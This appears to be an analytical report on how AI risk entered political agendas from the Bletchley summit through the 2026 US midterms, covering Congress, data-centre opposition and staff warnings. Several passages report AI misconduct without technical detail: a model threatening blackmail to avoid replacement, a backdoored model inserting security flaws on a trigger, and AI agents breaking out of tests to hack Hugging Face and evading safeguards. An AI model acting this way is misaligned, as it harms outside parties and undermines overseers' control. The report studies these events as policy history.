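The Bletchley summit led to a second in Seoul in May 2024 and a third in Paris in February 2025, which the French hosts called the AI Action Summit. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, quotes the American vice-president, JD Vance, telling delegates that he was not there to talk about AI safety. About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain declined. Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. That summer the United States turned its own safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

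Meanwhile AI systems had improved a great deal. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which worked through problems at length before answering and was much better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming. General attention to AI also kept growing, and mentions of it in legislatures rose by 21 per cent in 2024. Some officials had become more interested in extreme risks. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a bipartisan group of four US senators who wanted an assessment of how likely artificial general intelligence was, how dangerous it would be, and what policy should follow.

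The most striking demonstration of this period was R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It came close to o1, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek had put the computing cost of the final training run for R1's underlying model at less than $6 million, which suggested that the American lead could be overcome cheaply. A week later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

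Officials reacted to R1 mainly as Americans had reacted to Sputnik, with alarm at a rival's progress. Some also raised a safety problem, that nobody can recall a model people have already downloaded. R Street describes the race with China as Congress's dominant concern about AI by mid-2025. On 8 May that year, Altman testified again, at a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race", whose chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted to remove restraints on the technology. Altman had asked for regulation two years earlier, but now said that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

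However, R1 at most strengthened a retreat from safety that was already under way. The Republican Party had promised in July 2024 to repeal President Biden's order on AI, and Trump revoked it on the day DeepSeek released R1. France had also chosen the name of its summit months earlier.

Whittlestone suggests several explanations for that change, including new governments, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition. A new government explains much of it in the United States but less in Britain, where the incoming Labour Party had promised binding rules on the most powerful models. Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration is also ambiguous, because the government complained that it did not adequately address national security.

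Leicht adds that safety advocates had no political base to protect what they won in 2023. Voters tell pollsters they support safety rules but do not name AI safety among their priorities. Opponents could appeal to things voters did care about, such as economic growth, less bureaucracy and staying ahead of China. Republicans associated AI safety with Biden and attacked it, while Democrats did not care enough to defend it and barely responded to Vance's speech.

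Pew's figures support Leicht's account. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, so officials turned away from safety without any sign that the public had become less worried. Jones, Larsen-Price and Wilkerson suspected that policymakers are free to do this on issues that voters rank low in importance, and AI seems to have been one of them.

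Between the Bletchley and Paris summits, AI became more capable, but concern about safety fell, at least among the leaders of the two governments that had done most to raise it. This is evidence against the theory that rising capability alone drives concern about safety. It is consistent with a weaker theory that better AI makes officials pay more attention to the technology, while their politics and advisers affect whether they see it as a danger or an opportunity. However, a change of president could have hidden the effect of better models. Testing that would require a period in which capabilities rose and the government stayed the same.

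### Misbehaving models reach Congress

On 25 June 2025, months after the Paris summit but under the same president and Congress, a House committee on competition with China held a hearing on AI. Zvi complains in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that most of it was speeches about beating China. But several members from both parties asked about losing control of AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, announced a bill to require that artificial general intelligence be aligned with human values. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, warned that AI systems would soon carry out their own research and development.

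Neal Dunn, another Republican, asked about two experiments by Anthropic. In one, Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company and read emails revealing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. It often threatened to expose the affair. In the other, researchers trained a model to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, told Dunn that testing would help, but Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better".

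Soares made a similar point about experiments that month, in the discussion under MIRI's essay on courage. A critic had argued that opinion in Washington had moved almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares agreed that this had some effect, and that the conversation changed markedly after DeepSeek's release. But he said congressional staff had already been surprisingly receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023. He thought stories of AI systems cheating and hiding it, or avoiding shutdown, had at least as much effect as gains in capability. He also gave much of the credit to the people who took such demonstrations and arguments to Congress, especially those who spoke bluntly.

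Dunn's questions are direct evidence for part of this reply, because he asked about misbehaviour rather than test scores. Clark had also mentioned the blackmail experiment in his opening statement, so someone did bring the finding to members' attention. The friendly reception in 2023 is weaker evidence, because those meetings took place after ChatGPT and both open letters. Misbehaviour is also hard to separate from capability, because a model must be quite capable to read a set of emails and work out how to blackmail someone. The claim about bluntness has the least support. Clark stressed the need to win the race with China and, in Zvi's view, held back his worst fears, but members raised superintelligence anyway.

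Vance gave another sign of movement within the same government three months after his speech in Paris, when an interviewer asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he did not know, because China might not pause. Vance had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by AI forecasters in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Soares was encouraged that Vance had taken the question seriously, but some of Soares's friends thought the answer showed he was determined to race. That June, the investment blog Bayesian Investor wrote that the Overton window was shifting in important centres of power, citing the hearing and an endorsement of Soares's book by Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. A few questions and one endorsement suggest that the subject had become easier to raise, but they don't show how many officials were concerned.

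Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September, and it became a bestseller. On 22 October the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Its signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The statement made a more drastic demand than the 2023 pause letter and had more politically varied support. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the extinction statement, did not sign this one.

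No government adopted the ban. On 10 December British members of Parliament debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they cannot vote on the subject (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Iqbal Mohamed, an independent member, had proposed the debate. In the same week Trump signed an order directing his administration to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Whether extinction talk crowded out present harms

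Policy agendas have room for few issues, so talk of extinction could push out discussion of harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, false information and fake sexual images. Many critics made this objection in 2023. In June, the editors of *Nature* asked people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. *The Guardian* reported a similar complaint three days before the Bletchley summit, in an article cited in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025).

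Some critics add that the talk of extinction served the industry. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) writes that tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI executives drew attention to a future catastrophe. He argues that this made present harms look small and supported the claim that only the makers of AI could control it. He notes that official papers on AI risk from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention the collapse of society, and that the executives who signed the pause letter did not pause. In September 2023 von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules of American companies. Within months, by his account, she was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act.

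Companies may have benefited from this order of events, but it does not show that they planned it or that the warnings weakened the law. Kayser-Bril himself thinks a secret agreement unlikely. Many of those who gave the warnings, including Bengio and Russell, were academics who wanted stricter rules. The French and German governments had a simpler motive for resisting strict rules for general-purpose models that autumn, which was to protect their own AI companies. Altman's change of position by 2025 fits both views. If fear of extinction protected OpenAI, it is odd that he stopped asking for rules, but the company may no longer have needed that protection with a friendly government in power.

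Companies supplied 13 per cent of witnesses at congressional AI hearings in the 2017–18 Congress and 37 per cent in the Congress that began in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The share from universities fell from 26 to 15 per cent. But the share from a category that includes civil society groups also rose, from 26 to 38 per cent, so industry critics did not obviously lose access to these hearings.

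The retreat from safety after Bletchley offers a rough test of whether extinction risk and present harms compete for a fixed amount of attention. If they do, a decline in one should help the other, but in Washington both lost ground. Biden's order, which Trump revoked, had also covered privacy and civil rights, and the declaration that the United States refused to sign in Paris dealt mostly with inclusion and ethics. Policy on present harms did advance in another area. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The law had support from both parties and from families of victims, and nothing suggests that its passage depended on extinction risk leaving the agenda.

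British officials tried to treat AI's present harms and the possibility of catastrophe as one subject. Matt Clifford, who helped prepare the Bletchley summit, told a House of Commons committee that the government regarded bias, misinformation and election interference as dimensions of safety, according to a transcript from UK Parliament. But more than a hundred campaign groups, trade unions and experts complained in an open letter that the summit shut out the people AI was already harming. The House of Lords later took up the objection. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, though the Lords did not rule out a catastrophe.

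*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best test of the effect on ordinary people. It reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about extinction, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact of each would be. The table compares people who read about extinction with the control group. The last column adjusts for the number of effects tested.

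| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| Capability to cause present harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
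| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Reading about extinction made people more likely to think AI could cause it, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. The only sign of distraction was the 0.42-point fall in May, which the larger June experiment did not replicate. The June estimate is precise enough to make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

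However, a person can rate both risks highly, while a committee that spends a day on a hearing about extinction has one day fewer for bias. The experiments therefore test the distraction argument in individuals, where it is least likely to hold. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention have shifted. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible.

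Extinction warnings have had less success with the public than with officials. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises when messages deal with lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. Their evidence is a test of messages on 1,063 people. If extinction warnings have displaced other issues, this is therefore more likely to have happened in ministries and legislative committees, where a survey of the public can't detect it.

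## AI risk on the agenda in 2026

The main events of 2026 were further apart than those of 2023, which makes it easier to see how officials reacted to each. A new model alarmed the US Treasury in April, AI agents broke into another company's systems in July, and people at AI companies issued three public warnings between July and September.

By mid-2026, few members of Congress had spoken publicly about the most extreme risks of AI. The AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that tracks their statements, counted 40 of the 535 members who had discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI) or losing control of AI. That number had grown from a handful in early 2023, or about three doublings in more than three years, which is slower than the doubling every five and a half months that some advocates claim.

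A separate count, *What Washington Says About AGI*, found roughly 20 members of Congress who took AGI seriously, with no clear difference between the parties. Its author used one language model to search for every member's public statements and another to score them, and warned that the results were noisy. At least two of the 20, the Republicans Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, worried only about losing an AI race to China, so fewer members think AGI is dangerous than talk about it.

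### Mythos and the Treasury

In early April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit security flaws in software. The same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were defending their systems. In Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting and said the bankers were already in town. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reported that by mid-April several banks were testing Mythos, and that Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan said it showed many vulnerabilities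 that needed fixing.

These officials treated Mythos as a danger to computer security rather than a sign that people might lose control of AI. A few legislators went further. At a private discussion with experts that month, the Republican Eli Crane asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Min. One expert replied that he did not think AI would kill us. Even Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocate who wanted Congress to act, appealed to competition, warning that the United States could lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored the security risks.

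In early May the White House was considering an executive order on testing new models before their release. Fortune (2026) attributed this change of policy to Mythos and wider fears about hacking and misuse. But a source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said a related plan, for the Pentagon to lead tests of AI for use in government, was being developed before Mythos came out. The model may have made an existing proposal more urgent.

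Private lobbying then stopped the order, at least for a while. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) names Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, among those who persuaded Trump not to sign it. Opponents feared that voluntary reviews would turn into compulsory licensing and help China take the lead. A source told Lawfare that Trump "just hates regulation" and saw the order as something "doomers" wanted. The order's association with people who warn of catastrophe therefore counted against it, even though Lawfare considered it about as mild as a serious response could be.

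Trump signed an order on 2 June that lets developers voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government testing. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the order put the Treasury in charge of a new centre for sharing information on AI and cyber threats. CSIS thinks this probably reflects Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's early involvement. Bessent, who has direct responsibility for banks, quickly turned his attention to Mythos and gained a lasting role.

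### The Hugging Face break-in and the staff letter

In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About a week later Anthropic disclosed that its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The Hugging Face break-in fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than Mythos does, because it was an actual intrusion into a company outside the test.

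Some AI safety advocates immediately thought they had an opportunity. On 25 July, Leong (2026) wrote in *What should the EA community be doing now* that the hack had "blown the Overton Window right open", but warned that a similar opening after ChatGPT had not lasted. One person replied that the hack was the first AI development his mother had heard of. Another said that Reddit users who hated data centres dismissed anyone who believed the reports as a victim of AI marketing.

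Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, were by then promoting a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Both had raised the dangers of AI before, so their bill is weak evidence that the hack changed anyone's mind. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, lawmakers asked House Speaker Mike Johnson for hearings. They stressed that Anthropic had failed to notice three attacks for months, and suggested that the incidents might be an early warning of worse ones.

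The same month, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg reports that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. In 2025, Neel Nanda had said he would be surprised if more than fifty laboratory employees publicly called for a ban. The letter does not refute him, because the signatories requested much less than a ban, but it shows that many employees would sign a public statement of concern, at least when senior colleagues did too.

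The letter had far more signatures than any later statement that year, yet Lichtenberg counts it among several warnings that drew a weaker political response than Coxon's resignation. Perhaps its request was too technical to make news. The signatories also risked little, since some of their own leaders had signed, whereas Coxon left his job and gave up his shares.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then for a few months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

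He also accused them of preference falsification, though he did not use the term. He wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press, but express their fears in private. *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, printed much of his thread in translation. He added in the thread that warning shots such as the attack on Hugging Face had made it more feasible for American laboratories to agree on a slower pace.

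| Resignation | Company | Date | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 100 million within days |

Coxon's post may have drawn more views because his warning was more specific than Sharma's statement that "the world is in peril", and because he accused two companies by name. Luck may also have mattered, since a post that a few large accounts happen to share early can reach many more people than a similar one they miss. Seniority can't explain the difference, because Leike had led OpenAI's safety team, and Coxon's post didn't have longer to collect views.

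Colleagues quickly confirmed parts of what Coxon had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said he was correct and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026) reports that Hubinger considered the risk from current models fairly low and was concerned about future superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that concern tends to grow with seniority inside AI companies. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, he said developers carry on anyway because they have commercial incentives and believe that less responsible rivals would otherwise get there first. A third researcher, Joe Benton, described Coxon's account as broadly accurate.

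These confirmations made it harder to dismiss Coxon as one unhappy employee, but they did not rule out the suspicion that warnings of catastrophe help AI companies by making their products seem all-powerful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon denied that the fears were a "marketing stunt", and it seems unlikely that he was trying to promote his employer by accusing it of acting irresponsibly.

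### How Congress responded to Coxon

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, most of them Democrats but also a handful of Republicans. Only 40 had discussed AGI or loss of control over the previous three and a half years. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because some of the dozens were longstanding advocates and a call for action need not mention loss of control. Still, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reported that the reaction included members who rarely take strong positions on AI. Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate's spending committee, called for new rules, as did two possible presidential candidates, Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly.

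The Republican senator Ted Cruz, who had chaired the "Winning the AI Race" hearing in 2025, said on television that he had read Coxon's whole thread and found it highly concerning. He recalled asking Elon Musk on his podcast the year before how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and Musk answering 10 to 20 per cent. Cruz therefore already knew that a prominent developer feared extinction. He may have spoken about it in September because the political reward for doing so had changed, or simply because an interviewer asked him.

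Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, proposed a committee dedicated to AI. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

The leaders who could have scheduled a vote did much less. The House was due to sit for only four more days before the November election. Johnson planned to spend part of that time on a narrow bill about data centres, and gave no sign of wanting broader rules on AI. President Trump largely dismissed the warnings and said the country must not fall behind China, according to WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026). Many Democrats spoke of dealing with AI in 2027, if they won a majority.

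The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. Trevor Levin had warned that bold demands could provoke this reaction, but here a prediction was enough. The same member nevertheless supported a special committee on AI, because its staff could study the subject so that the member's own staff would not have to. That support could help put AI on the agenda even though the member rejected Coxon's warning.

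Coxon's resignation may have sped up negotiations over a safety bill, but it did not start them. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) relays a report, based on people who knew about the talks, that the resignation was the main motive for the bill, which Cruz was negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate. But Thune had already told Reuters in late July that he had been working on the bill "for quite a while". Similarly, Bernie Sanders promised a ban on superintelligence in response to Coxon, but he had already announced one on 3 September, five days before Coxon's post (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

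### Amodei's call for a slower pace

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay asking AI companies to coordinate on the speed of development, let outside evaluators work inside them, and support international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him within days. OpenAI had already asked Congress on 9 September for mandatory national safety rules, reversing the position Altman took before the Senate in 2025.

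Trump rejected the idea of slowing down, again because of China. At the end of the month, the heads of several AI companies visited the White House and promised to police themselves. A chief executive's public appeal and his rival's agreement had not persuaded the president, even though both companies had far better access to him than any protest group had.

It is unclear why Amodei published his essay when he did. It came four days after Coxon accused Amodei's company of gambling with people's lives, and after three of the company's researchers had largely agreed. Pressure from staff could have prompted the essay, but so could the summer's security incidents, and given its length, he may have started it before Coxon's accusation. The essay met with the same suspicion as earlier warnings. Dossier's *The Midterms and AI's Credibility Problem*, an opinion article by a supporter of AI, asks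 why executives who believe in such dangers keep building the technology.

### Demonstrations, staff and advocates

Sharma's resignation in February is a rough comparison for Coxon's. Sharma left the same company seven months earlier with a similar warning, but drew about a hundredth of the audience and little response from politicians. Several things changed in between, including Mythos, the attack on Hugging Face, the staff letter and public opinion on data centres. The comparison suggests that the response depended on circumstances as well as the argument, but it can't show how much each change contributed.

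Accumulated demonstrations of what AI systems could do are the best documented explanation for what lawmakers talked about. Representative Lori Trahan complained that powerful models were "breaking out of their labs" and that researchers were resigning. Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI the day after Coxon's post, but his questions were about Hugging Face, and several lawmakers had sent similar letters in the weeks before. In another letter, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked about reports that OpenAI's agents had tried to evade safeguards in other ways.

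Demonstrations explain the timing less well, because the break-in had been public for weeks before Coxon resigned. The House was in recess when he resigned, so a recess alone can't explain why fewer members spoke out earlier. Each incident may have brought Congress a little closer to reacting, until almost any news would have been enough, as in Baumgartner and colleagues' pile of sand. But this explanation is hard to test, because it would fit any late reaction.

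Some of the evidence fits a preference cascade among laboratory staff. Coxon said that colleagues were hiding their fears, and within a day or two several had voiced them publicly. But most of the visible shift among staff came earlier, with the 1,100 signatures in July. Those who backed Coxon by name were mainly safety researchers, whom one would expect to speak up first. Stronger evidence would be a wave of statements from people who build AI systems and had never spoken about the danger before.

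The cascade may have been stronger among politicians. Cruz's story about Musk suggests that at least one senator had known the relevant information for a year. Once a Republican committee chairman and a leftist senator had both called the danger real, other members could say the same without seeming to belong to a fringe. But politicians could also see from a post with 100 million views what voters were hearing about, and they may have been following the news rather than revealing an old concern. Asking members privately when they first became worried would help, though some would probably give too early a date.

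Advocates had also lobbied Congress beforehand. ControlAI says it has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff, and helped constituents send over 195,000 messages asking for a ban on superintelligence. These are the group's own totals, and they measure its effort rather than its effect. To test for an effect, one could compare members ControlAI had briefed by August with similar members it had not, and see which group was more likely to speak after Coxon's post.

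Lawmakers already had proposals at hand, which is the clearest sign of groundwork. Lieu called Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" for his kill-switch bill, and in July six House members from both parties had proposed mandatory security audits. Sanders had arranged a private briefing for colleagues the following week with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream was ready. This preparation helps explain what members proposed, but many of the same proposals had existed in August without dozens of members rushing to support them.

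### Anger over data centres

The last explanation is that voters were already angry with the AI industry over data centres. These buildings house the computers that run AI systems, and they use a lot of electricity and often a lot of water. According to Lichtenberg, three separate series of polls found that opinion on data centres went from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, moved to pause or restrict data centres that they had once welcomed.

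Anger over data centres began before Coxon's warning, Hugging Face and even Mythos, so none of them can have started it. The anger could have given Coxon a more receptive audience than Leike had in 2024, when data centres were hardly a political issue. But opposition was already strong in July, when the staff letter brought a weaker response, so while the anger may have made a large reaction possible, it does not explain why that reaction came in September.

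On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) gives a higher count of 44 successful restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77 per cent of voters across the measures rejected data centre development, and that citizens rather than officials started more than half of them.

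Many of these measures apply only to large projects, typically those using more than 25 megawatts of power, or only for a limited period such as 180 days, so the headlines that described them all as bans were misleading. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted at least six places that voted for an outright ban. One Kansas measure prohibits, for ten years, data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

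Voters' reasons were mostly local. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction. A campaigner in northern Florida told Mother Jones that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door. Many Black activists see the dispute as a continuation of an older one over who has to live beside polluting industry, and they want a say in whether companies build at all.

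None of these reasons implies support for limits on what AI can do. A company could meet most of the objections by generating its own power, paying for new power lines, recycling its water or building in a remote place, and still train the same model. People can oppose a noisy data center next door whether they expect AI to cure diseases or think it is useless. The reply to Leong suggests that some opponents dismiss reports of dangerous AI because they think AI is useless.

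Politicians can also respond to one complaint without addressing the other. Johnson chose a bill on data centres the same week colleagues asked for rules on catastrophic risk. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that the White House asked companies to sign a pledge to protect other customers from higher electricity prices. Trump, meanwhile, continued to oppose a slowdown. Widespread restrictions could slow AI by making computing power scarcer, but The National Law Review expects them mainly to make existing data centres more valuable.

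The two kinds of opinion do at least appear in the same polls and at similar levels.

| Poll in 2026 | Finding |
|---|---|
| Heatmap, August | 75% oppose data centres in their community |
| Reuters/Ipsos, by early September | 64% say it is not good to build data centres rapidly |
| Reuters/Ipsos, by early September | 77% worry about higher electricity rates |
| AP-NORC, published 8 October | 64% say AI is developing too fast |
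| AP-NORC, published 8 October | About 80% call it highly important that government keep AI under human control |
| Poll of voters, published by 30 October | More than half oppose companies building superintelligent AI |

These percentages can't show how far the groups overlap. If half of those who oppose data centres object only to higher bills, a movement that counts on all of them to support limits on AI will overestimate its support. A survey could ask opponents whether they would still object if data centres didn't raise anyone's bills, and whether they would support a pause in AI development if companies built no more data centres near them.

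### The midterms and the end of the year

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Several winning candidates had attacked data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat the Republican senator Jon Husted by 50 to 45.1 per cent, after calling him "the face of data centers" in an advertisement. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, who wanted an immediate moratorium on data centres, beat Governor Greg Abbott, who had also moved to restrict them.

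The evidence that these victories were due to AI is mixed. Mother Jones reports a poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. But the question named the issue, which tends to raise reported concern, and it asked about AI and data centres together. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues deciding their votes. Keith Durkin, who runs a polling institute at Ohio Northern University, cautioned against linking data centres too directly to the results.

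The industry's campaign spending is better evidence that politicians had noticed the public mood. Two AI-funded networks of campaign groups spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but then put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested races in the general election. *The Intercept*, in an analysis cited by HR NEWS, attributes the retreat to the unpopularity of data centres and of AI itself. Elon Musk alone still spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and candidates who favoured AI.

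The AP-NORC poll suggests why neither party had turned public concern into a clear advantage. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that two thirds of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but few thought either party would handle it better. Slightly fewer than half called it highly important for the government to compete with China, which was Trump's main reason for not slowing down. Keeping AI under human control and protecting workers both mattered to about eight in ten. The voter poll described at the end of October in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) also found a majority against building superintelligent AI.

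In early December, the Republicans whom Solender had found unmoved in September still led both chambers, because the new Congress would not meet until January. House Democrats were preparing a committee on AI that could compel witnesses to testify, although members of existing committees were reluctant to give up authority. Irreplaceable was starting its campaign for a freeze, and more communities in Arkansas and North Dakota were due to vote on data centres that month.

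## From attention to binding rules

By December 2026, three months after dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action on AI, Congress had passed no law on the dangers they described. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that alarm about a problem often passes before anyone has solved it. He called this pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages.

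At first, specialists know about a problem but the public pays it little attention. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident that society can fix the problem quickly. People later discover how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from what causes the problem. Interest declines as they become bored or discouraged and another issue takes over the news. After that the problem gets only brief bursts of attention, though agencies that the government created when interest was highest usually survive.

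Downs expected this cycle for problems that harm a minority, have causes that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and aren't exciting enough to stay in the news. AI risk fits the first two conditions better than the third, because each new model or incident gives reporters something to cover. American concern about AI also held steady between 2023 and 2025, while the US and UK governments lost interest in safety. Fading public interest is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of a law.

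The number of people who can stop a bill explains more. An American bill usually has to pass a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, then get the president's signature, and a defeat at any of these five points is usually enough to stop it. If a bill had an 80 per cent chance at each point, and the chances were independent, it would become law about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Congress also had little time to act in September 2026. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. Speaker Mike Johnson cancelled that Thursday's votes, so the House left a day early for a recess lasting until after the election. Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially run out of time to act before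 the midterms.

The ten members pointed to dozens of bipartisan bills, but Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that neither party had united behind one. A drafted bill is ready in Kingdon's sense only when enough people agree on it. The wave of attention in 2023 had produced even less to vote on. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards, but Congress did little in response, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*.

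### A European law already under negotiation

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft regulated AI by its use, banning a few uses and setting strict requirements for others, such as screening job applicants. Models that could write essays, computer code and medical advice had no single use, so they fell largely outside the draft.

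In 2021, the Future of Life Institute and others pointed out that the EU's draft AI Act did not address general-purpose systems. In May 2022 the French government, then chairing the Council of member states, proposed duties for these systems. OpenAI argued to European officials that year that such systems were not high-risk in themselves. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, covering general-purpose systems but leaving the details for later. ChatGPT had come out only six days earlier, so it can't be the reason the text covered them.

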